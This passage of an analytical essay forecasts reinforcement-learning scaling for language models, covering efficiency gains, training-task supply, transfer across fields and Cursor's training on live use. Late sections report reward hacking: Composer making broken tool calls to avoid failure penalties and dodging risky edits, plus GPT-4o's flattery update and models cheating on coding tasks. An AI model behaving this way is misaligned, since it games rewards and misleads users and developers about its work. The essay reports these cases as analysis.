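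A better loss function gets more learning out of the same rollouts. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the newer loss function makes the curve steeper (a *B* of 2.01 instead of 1.77), so training reaches 90% of its eventual gain with about 14% less compute if the midpoint stays the same. That reduction is small, but the same change mattered much more in weaker recipes.

Denser scoring gives credit for parts of a task. If a million-token attempt has ten stages that a program can check separately, the model can learn up to ten bits from it instead of one. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from partial scores, and measured no saving. The method also needs a reliable way to score the stages, which many tasks lack.

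Finally, developers can pass the gains from RL to the next base model by adding successful rollouts to its training data. The new model then learns up to about 3 bits from each token, by Ord's estimate, whereas RL on long reasoning provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek did a version of this with DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from an earlier form of R1 built on DeepSeek-V2.5. Training one model on another's outputs can greatly reduce the compute needed. In an older example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute, Epoch AI reports. But DistilBERT was a smaller copy, and a leading developer needs a model that outperforms the one it learns from.

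Carrying RL gains from one model generation to the next becomes more valuable as compute growth slows. Suppose each generation's RL run uses *g* times as much compute as the last, and all the gains carry over. The total compute of all runs so far is then *g* ÷ (*g* − 1) times that of the latest run. With tenfold growth per generation, keeping the earlier gains is like having 1.1 times the latest run's compute, which is hardly worth the effort. With 1.5-fold growth, it is like having three times as much.

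Multiplying all these savings together would be a mistake, because methods can overlap. In pretraining, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a set of improvements saved a factor of 7.9 when combined, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings. RL methods plausibly overlap too, since better task selection and better loss functions both reduce the compute spent on uninformative attempts. xAI's sixfold gain for Grok 4 shows that a large one-off gain is possible. Repeating it every year for three years would require a 216-fold gain, and better use of chips can provide only a small part of that.

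### Faster runs and higher ceilings

Improving efficiency helps less as a run approaches its ceiling. In the S-shaped example from the last section, where the ceiling is 60%, doubling efficiency at the midpoint raises the score from 40.0% to 46.7%. At ten times the midpoint compute, it raises the score from 56.4% to 58.1%. Raising the ceiling to 70% instead would add 9 points at that level of compute.

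Keeping chips busy speeds up a run but doesn't raise its ceiling, the highest score it can reach. The same is true of skipping tasks that the model has already mastered, at least if the rest of the recipe stays the same. Correcting the rounding problem in the ScaleRL experiments did raise the ceiling. Passing gains to a new base model could both speed up training and raise the ceiling, because the next RL run starts from a higher score and the new base may be able to learn more.

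Effective compute is a poor measure of improvements that raise the ceiling, which is the score a run approaches as compute grows. With the rounding problem uncorrected, the fitted ScaleRL curve has a ceiling of 52%, so no amount of compute would bring it to 55%. The compute saved by correcting the problem is therefore finite at a score of 45% but infinite at 55%. A yearly efficiency figure averages improvements that raise the ceiling with those that only reduce the compute needed to approach it, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether RL on a given set of tasks will keep producing gains.

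### Kaplan's claim

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The claim fits the small training runs that Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models, but it goes further than the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 with compute held constant, a little over half. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 puts the share between a fifth and nine-tenths. Kaplan can see training data that outsiders can't, and a larger share for 2026 seems plausible.

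But "algorithmic progress" usually covers every source of improvement except training compute, including better data. Epoch AI suspects that most of it comes from better data, and finds data the better explanation for capability gains in a year when training compute hardly grew. Some of what Kaplan calls algorithmic progress may therefore depend on a supply of new tasks and examples.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the compute for experiments would slow progress by 27% if labour stayed the same.

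In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, and better algorithms don't make up for any of the slowdown. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that software alone cannot produce runaway progress. The model also concerns total compute, which can keep growing fourfold each year even after RL reaches its catch-up point, so the result applies in full only if growth in total compute slows too.

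### Improvements that pay only at larger scale

Some algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly poor pretraining loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they accounted for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, whose benefits both depend on scale, made up 88% of that gain when measured logarithmically.

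If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from developers using more compute on a few old ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using larger totals from the same research, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. These numbers rest on an extreme extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the estimates go up to 10<sup>23</sup>.

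People also disagree about whether researchers need large runs to discover such improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help disproportionately at high compute from those that help at any scale. Epoch AI's summary of that work, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the summary replied that the three largest had all started at tiny scale. Both could be partly right, since a researcher may find an idea in a small experiment and learn its full value only from a large one.

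Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. Davidson asks whether AI systems could keep improving AI rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, but the argument also applies to slower compute growth. It depends on how companies measure efficiency. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 algorithms at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match them, and the gain is 2.5-fold. Scale inflated the estimate only slightly because compute had only tripled. The Transformer's gain looks much more dependent on scale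 because it is measured across many orders of magnitude of compute.

This seems convincing for pretraining, where compute grows a few-fold between models, but less so for RL, where compute at first grew much faster. Forethought thinks RL improvement probably depends strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, and because RL on small models levels off at much lower performance. It calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

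Suppose a new RL recipe gains twice as many points per tenfold increase in compute as the old one, and both start from the same score at the same compute. After a fourfold increase, the new recipe matches what the old one would reach after a sixteenfold increase, so it needs a quarter of the compute. After a thousandfold increase, it needs a thousandth. A developer that scaled RL a thousandfold in a year would therefore measure a much larger efficiency gain from the same invention than one that scaled it fourfold. Efficiency figures from the years of fast RL scaling may be too high for the years that follow. A developer could check by running its newest recipe with the previous year's RL compute, as Davidson suggests for training in general.

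## Are there enough training tasks, and do gains spread beyond mathematics and code?

Developers have so far found enough training tasks to keep RL growing, partly because they can use far more compute on each task than they did in 2024. Whether that continues depends on how far the gains spread. If training on mathematics and code also makes a model better at law, accounting and office software, developers need a large supply of tasks in only a few fields. Otherwise they need separate tasks for every field, and a shortage of tasks could limit RL before a shortage of chips does.

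### What makes a task usable

Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment companies and AI developers what makes a good training task. The most consistent answer was that the model shouldn't be able to score well by cheating. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug in a software project may look through later versions of the project and copy the real fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

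Several interviewees also wanted tasks to be easy enough that the model succeeds on at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 28% for a group of 16. A developer can therefore make harder tasks usable by running more rollouts on each, which takes more compute. If the model never succeeds, the task may be broken, and someone has to solve it independently to find out.

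Tasks can also be too easy, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Models can reach that rate quickly. A set of AIME-level problems would have gone from hard to nearly used up between GPT-4o and o1.

But as a model improves, some tasks that were too hard become usable for training. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle that was not in the training data. The base version of Qwen solved 25% of the BoxNet problems at least once in 64 attempts. After RL on mathematics it solved 34%, and after RL on mathematics and code it solved 37%. Developers run short only if tasks become too easy faster than harder ones become usable. The harder tasks presumably cost more, since fewer people can write or check them.

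### Forecasts in which tasks run out

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which gave the 2025 estimate of when RL would catch up, also warned that suitable training problems are limited and that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones.

Nesov went further, arguing that RL might have to stop early if people had to write the problems by hand. The number and quality of the tasks, or the size of the base model, would set the stopping point, and it might even be impossible to spend $100 million on RL usefully. Other developers had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks with training sets of only 15,000 to 120,000 problems, and nobody had shown publicly that RL kept working far beyond that scale.

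The concern that there are too few training problems now looks weaker in mathematics, where Microsoft AI has since trained on more than 5 million mathematics and science problems. The concern about training too long on a limited set has more support, because performance in the ScaleRL runs levelled off on a fixed set of problems, although the model's size was part of the reason.

### Mechanize's case for mass production

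Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, accepted that existing tasks were far too few and argued that developers could mass-produce more. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) based their estimate of how many are needed on DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to solve them all, or about six years without a break. An RL run with a thousand times more compute, about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would need 50 million hours of tasks, or about 6,000 years, if the number of rollouts per task and passes through the data stayed the same. Because neither number is known for future runs, they gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

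The number of tasks depends on their length. Fifty million hours is 600 million five-minute problems, about 6 million tasks that each take a working day, or about 310,000 that each take a working month. Nobody will write 600 million good problems by hand, but people could conceivably write a few hundred thousand long ones.

For long tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training". The developer takes an existing program, writes a detailed specification, and has the model rebuild the program from it. A grader can check the result by running both versions and comparing their behaviour. Software is abundant, and rebuilding a large program takes a person months, so this method could supply many long tasks.

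They conceded that thorough tests still take real engineering work, that programmers rarely copy software exactly, and that a model trained this way might still be poor at management and open-ended planning. Mechanize also sells training environments, so it benefits if developers believe they need many more. Still, at least one large developer has moved in this direction. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 on generating whole code repositories and on large end-to-end projects, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta also said it had widened the range of environments while increasing compute for coding.

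### How many tasks a large run needs

Two months later, Mechanize argued that developers should pay much more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of training on one task like this:

500,000 tokens per rollout × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying a lower-quality task. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 and said $20,000 was possible but rare, so prices had moved towards the forecast without clearly reaching it.

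The $480 figure is probably too high because it uses the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. That price reflects the revenue xAI gives up by not selling the compute, which can be well above what the compute costs. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt assumed $0.10 to $1 per rollout, compared with the $7.50 implied by Mechanize's figures, and estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 per task.

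The less a training run spends on compute per task, the more tasks it needs to reach a given size. At $480 of compute per task, an RL run costing $1.2 billion would need 2.5 million tasks. With Greenblatt's range for compute per task, it would need between 1.2 million and 120 million. If each task cost $1,000 to obtain, the smallest number would cost $1.2 billion, about as much as the run itself, though later runs could reuse the tasks. The largest would cost $120 billion, which no developer could pay. Whether tasks or chips run out first therefore depends on where in Greenblatt's range the compute per task falls.

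The trend is easier to read than the level. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that the length of model transcripts was growing fivefold a year. The number of tasks a run needs grows like this:

growth in tasks = growth in RL compute ÷ growth in compute per task

At the o3 pace, RL compute grows a thousandfold a year. If compute per task grows fivefold, a developer needs 200 times as many tasks each year. If RL compute grows only fourfold, with the same growth in compute per task, the developer needs longer tasks but no more of them. A shortage of tasks was therefore most likely while RL compute was growing fastest, and is less likely now that growth slows after the catch-up point.

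Ord pointed out that a pass-or-fail score carries little information, so longer tasks can use up compute without the model learning proportionally more. They are still worth using if they build skills that can't be learned from short ones, such as noticing a mistake made hours earlier.

### What developers are buying

Producing usable coding tasks can take a lot of raw material. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It kept changes that solved a well-described problem and came with tests, then checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model, about a hundredth of the 2.5 million in the example above.

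Developers can get more coding tasks by buying private code or by having a model insert bugs into working programs. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their code. The shortage is worse in other kinds of agent work. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, benchmarks there hold a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one.

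Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, roughly a ninth of its projected research compute spending that year. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. The Mercor figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

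Most spending figures, however, cover more than RL tasks. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough industry estimate of over $10 billion a year for all training data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) puts the six largest Chinese developers' spending with American data firms at about $500 million a year, with no separate figure for environments. Estimates for environments alone can be far smaller. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

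OpenAI plans to increase its spending on training tasks about 1.5-fold a year, to $8 billion by 2030. If its compute grew fourfold a year, compute per dollar of task spending would rise about 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI must therefore have expected either that each dollar of tasks would support much more training or that its compute would grow less than fourfold a year.

Careful supervision is scarcer than expertise. The founder of a company that makes reinforcement learning environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher complained that many of the website copies sold for training are too buggy to use.

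AI systems could eventually do much of this work. Greenblatt guessed in September 2025 that engineers need a few days to build a good new class of environments. He also guessed that a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to do it mostly alone, which models might reach three years later. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so we can't easily tell how close models are. Greenblatt expected AI help to arrive gradually and doubted that better environments would push progress above its trend, because developers had been improving environments all along. On that view, the trend depends partly on these improvements, and progress would slow without them.

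### Two models, the same mathematics problems

The best controlled evidence on transfer here gives a discouragingly mixed answer. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using the same RL method, and tested both on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the scores before and after RL, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
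|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
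| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Across all 14, the median change was a gain of about 2 points for Qwen and a loss of about 1 point for Gemma. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the median gain was about 12 points for Qwen and about 2 for Gemma.

Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Gemma also improved so little in mathematics that there was little gain that could spread to other areas.

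Qwen, the model that gained most in mathematics, got worse on ToolUse, the closest of the 18 tests to agent work. ToolUse limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which could penalise a model that has learned to produce longer reasoning. But Qwen improved on a science test with the same limit, so the limit may not explain the whole drop.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains and losses to the same shift in strategies that they use to explain their scaling curves. On one programming problem, all 16 of Qwen's original answers compared every pair of positions directly. After RL on mathematics alone, 11 of 16 used binary search, a much faster method. A preference learned in mathematics seems to have helped with code in this case.

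The same process can also hurt performance. If RL on mathematics teaches a model to prefer careful derivation over looking something up, the model will probably do better on a physics problem and worse on a task where the answer is in a file. In their mathematical model, the more a new task resembles the training problems, the more the new preference carries over. This helps if a preferred strategy works on the new task, and hurts if none does, because training has made the model less likely to use the strategies that would have worked.

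An earlier study by Huan and colleagues, *Does math reasoning improve general LLM capabilities?* (2025), was more encouraging. It found that gains from RL on mathematics carried over to other fields more broadly than gains from supervised fine-tuning, and that RL preserved more of the model's existing abilities. Cheng and colleagues, who took their mathematics problems from that study, mostly saw the same contrast. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions cut Gemma's score on LiveCodeBench from 30.5% to 8.9%, while RL left it at 30.8%. RL's advantage over fine-tuning is thus fairly well supported, but reduced forgetting is a much weaker result than improvement in every field.

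### Does variety help?

Barnett and colleagues predicted that skills learned through RL would transfer better to new tasks if the training environments were more varied. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had learned from such varied text that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expected RL on thousands of different environments to have a similar effect. If so, we could learn little about frontier models from experiments on mathematics alone.

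Cheng and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on both mathematics and programming. It scored higher than the one trained on mathematics alone on all four mathematics benchmarks, all three programming benchmarks, and 8 of the 11 others. Its Planning score rose from 66.1% to 72.1%, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell further, to 20.6% and 56.7%. These results are suggestive at best, because there was only one run of each kind.

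Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found wider gains in commercial reasoning models, but developers don't disclose which fields they trained on, so outsiders can't tell transfer from direct training. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* gives a possible example of transfer in o3, which learned to locate photographs by zooming in and reasoning about details, apparently without specific training. But reasoning training helped little on the photo-location benchmark, so the ability to manipulate the image may have mattered more than the reasoning.

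Developers' purchases also suggest that training on mathematics and code doesn't improve other skills enough on its own, since developers would otherwise have little reason to pay for other kinds of tasks. Barber and Denain report growing demand for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, while one founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well. Kourabi and Patel add that spending on photography, music and design has increased. The purchases don't rule out partial transfer, because direct training may be the quickest way to a product that sells.

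Investors also seem to be betting against broad transfer. Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor and so has a commercial interest in the claim, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, and that every job will need its own agents.

### Fields without an automatic check

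If gains don't spread on their own, developers need a way to score work that no program can check. They usually use a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have another model grade each attempt against it. People write most rubrics today, though Kourabi and Patel describe companies trying to have models write them.

If lawyers write enough good rubrics, a developer can train a model directly on legal memos, so forecasters need to estimate the supply of rubrics rather than how far gains spread from mathematics and code. The gains can last only as long as a higher grade means better work. Even in code, many programs pass the same tests, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that some are much better designed, which the tests don't measure. A long RL run gives the model more chances to find whatever the grader overlooks, so progress in fields graded by rubrics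 may level off earlier than in mathematics, even with plenty of tasks left.

Models have improved at such work anyway. Kourabi and Patel report that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, human experts rated GPT-5.2's output as equal to or better than a professional's 71% of the time. They also describe developers buying tasks from doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, so we can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from direct training.

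In 2025, some people hoped that the methods behind OpenAI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would solve the grading problem beyond mathematics. Greenblatt doubted it, and guessed that outside mathematics the advance was worth less than three months of normal progress in agentic software engineering.

### Three cases

An example shows how much transfer matters to a forecast. Suppose work consists of 20 equally important fields, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points in any field that has its own training tasks. At today's scale, each such field needs 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to RL compute, and the developer can spend at most $10 billion on them.

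With broad transfer, training on mathematics and code raises performance in the other 18 fields as much as in those two. With partial transfer, the other fields gain half as much and need half as many tasks of their own to keep up. With no transfer, they gain nothing and need the full number of tasks.

| Transfer | Average gain per tenfold increase, training only on mathematics and code | Cost of tasks for equal gains in all fields | Growth in RL compute before tasks cost $10 billion | Time at fourfold growth a year |
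|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 points | $0.2 billion | 50-fold | 34 months |
| Partial | 5.5 points | $1.1 billion | 9-fold | 19 months |
| None | 1 point | $2 billion | 5-fold | 14 months |

Whether gains spread to other fields changes average progress by a factor of ten for a developer that trains only on mathematics and code. If a developer buys tasks in every field, it changes the date when tasks run out by 20 months, because the number of fields needing tasks multiplies the cost only once. At the o3 pace, the difference would be four months. If longer tasks mean the number of tasks has to grow only with the square root of compute, all three times double.

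The no-transfer row is based on the optimistic assumption that a developer can buy good tasks in every field. If 8 of the 20 fields have no reliable way to score an attempt, the average gain can't exceed 6 points per tenfold increase, however much the developer spends.

Cheng and colleagues' results fall between partial and no transfer, with losses in some fields. Models trained on more varied tasks may do better, so partial transfer seems the most reasonable assumption for frontier models, though actual transfer could be much broader or narrower. Mathematics and programming benchmarks can't show how much transfer occurs, because scores there rise by the same 10 points per tenfold increase in all three cases. METR's time horizon largely has the same limitation because of the tasks it is based on. A forecaster who extends either trend to AI progress in general assumes that gains transfer broadly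 or that developers will find good training tasks for everything else.

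## Can models keep improving by learning from use?

Users already bring AI models tasks from almost every field of work. A developer could train on those tasks instead of buying prepared ones, and the supply would grow as more people used the model. Cursor was doing this by September 2025, with small gains. Learning from use could help a lot with a shortage of tasks, but much less with a shortage of compute.

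### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, made the best-known case for the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that as models get stronger, they will soon outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. They want AI systems to generate their own data by acting in the world and learning from what happens, over months or years rather than in short conversations.

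One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But AlphaProof had a perfect check and could attempt a problem any number of times, while a model that drafts contracts for clients has neither advantage. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL systems never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones, but they think this is now possible because agents can use computers.

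They also want rewards to come from consequences. An expert can grade a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. If the expert's opinion is the reward, the system can't discover recipes that experts underrate. For a user who wants to get fitter, a separate network could calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's satisfaction would help correct that calculation over time.

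The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reached a similar view after spending over a hundred hours trying to use models for production work. He rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts, but he thought the main problem was that they didn't improve with practice the way a human editor does. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

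In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes the RL environments developers buy pointless, or they won't, and then human-level AI is not close. This seems too strong, because a model could learn enough from prepared tasks to be worth using, and could then improve further through use. Mowshowitz also objected, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that even models stuck at 2025 levels would transform the economy as people built around what they can do.

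The question was still open in September 2026. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that if AI hasn't transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reasons are poor generalisation and a failure to solve continual learning. Millidge thought it unlikely that AI would take that long.

### How Cursor trains on live use

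Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

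0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users saw fewer bad suggestions, which is useful, but the result doesn't show that the model got better at programming.

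Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards, partly based on the edits the model made.
3. The training software adjusts all of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.
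4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests. These include CursorBench, a set of private engineering tasks drawn mostly from Cursor's own code, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle starts again.

A fast cycle lets Cursor train on rollouts from the current version of the model or one very close to it. Tab's cycle was even faster, taking one and a half to two hours.

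Training on real use also avoids the errors of a simulation. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when an environment is fake.

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions with real users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish how many updates or how much compute the training took, so outsiders can't work out the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The measures also reflect user satisfaction more than the model's capability.

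### What it could add to the runway

Users can supply a very large number of tasks. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. If each brought one usable task a week, they would provide in one week twice the 2.5 million tasks that a $1.2 billion RL run needs at $480 of compute per task. Buying 5 million tasks at $1,000 each would cost $5 billion.

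The tasks users give a model match what people want done, and they probably get harder as users learn to trust the model with more. But people tend to stop giving a model the work it usually fails at, which includes many of the tasks it would need to learn from next.

Rollouts are plentiful too. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens in its RL stage. If each Composer cycle collects 5 billion tokens, Cursor would pass that total in about 12 weeks.

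The saving in compute is more modest. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If generation runs at 5% of a chip's peak speed and training at 30%, generation takes two-thirds of the chip time in RL. If customers have already paid for generation, the same chips can process three times as many rollouts. This one-time gain equals about nine and a half months of growth at fourfold a year.

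Waiting for users also limits the number of updates. If each five-hour cycle produces one update, a model gets about 1,750 a year. The longest ScaleRL run made 7,400, which would have taken more than four years at that pace. Each Cursor update uses far more data than a ScaleRL step (billions of tokens, against at most about 30 million), but much of that data only compensates for noisier rewards.

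### Weak signals and bad incentives

Ordinary RL compares several attempts at the same task, but a user's session can't be replayed. Feng (2026), in *Learning on the job*, identifies this as the hard part of training in real workflows. When a user is unhappy, the developer can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was impossible.

The effects are also small compared with the noise. Suppose 10% of Composer sessions drew a dissatisfied reply before the live training. A 3.13% reduction would lower this to 9.7%, and a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 140,000 sessions on each version. If the gain came evenly from 20 updates, confirming the effect of one update would take 400 times as many sessions, or more than 50 million. The check before each release can therefore catch a serious failure, but a slow decline could pass it many times in a row.

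Feedback will arrive later as agents take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a task takes a day, the model will have changed almost five times before the user responds. The developer must either train on outdated behaviour or update only once a day, or 365 times a year. However, Jackson and colleagues expect the later feedback to be clearer, because the user is judging finished work.

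Composer also learned behaviors that earned reward without improving its work. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

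Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. That is plausible for broken code, but not for bad behaviour that users like, and many people like being agreed with. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's own tests and a trial with users had both looked good before the release.

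A reward based on whether users keep a model's code is closer to the consequence-based rewards that Silver and Sutton want, and it is harder to earn by flattery, but users can also keep code because nobody has read it.

### Forgetting, privacy and testing

A neural network stores old and new skills in the same weights, so learning new skills can damage old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely separately. A model that trains on recent user requests could lose skills that users rarely need. RL on mathematics alone has already made some models worse at using tools.

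Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in the answer, having co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Developers can also mix older tasks into each update, but this uses compute and again requires a prepared set of tasks.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, deliberate sabotage by users and undoing updates among the problems that companies must solve before they let a deployed model change itself routinely. Privacy probably matters most to how long reinforcement learning scaling can sustain fast progress. Law firms, hospitals and banks have good reason to keep their work out of a shared model, and prepared tasks in their fields are hard to score. Learning from use may therefore add the most tasks in programming,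 where AI developers already have the most.

Frequent updates also leave little time for safety testing. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, a model updated every five hours will have gone through about 67 versions before the results arrive. GitHub moves more slowly with its code suggestions, training dozens of candidate models a month and testing them offline, then on its own staff, then on a share of users. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that much alignment research assumes that a model's weights stay fixed after release. A developer could run full evaluations at intervals and return to the last approved version if one failed, but users would have been working with untested versions in the meantime.

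### Notes instead of new weights

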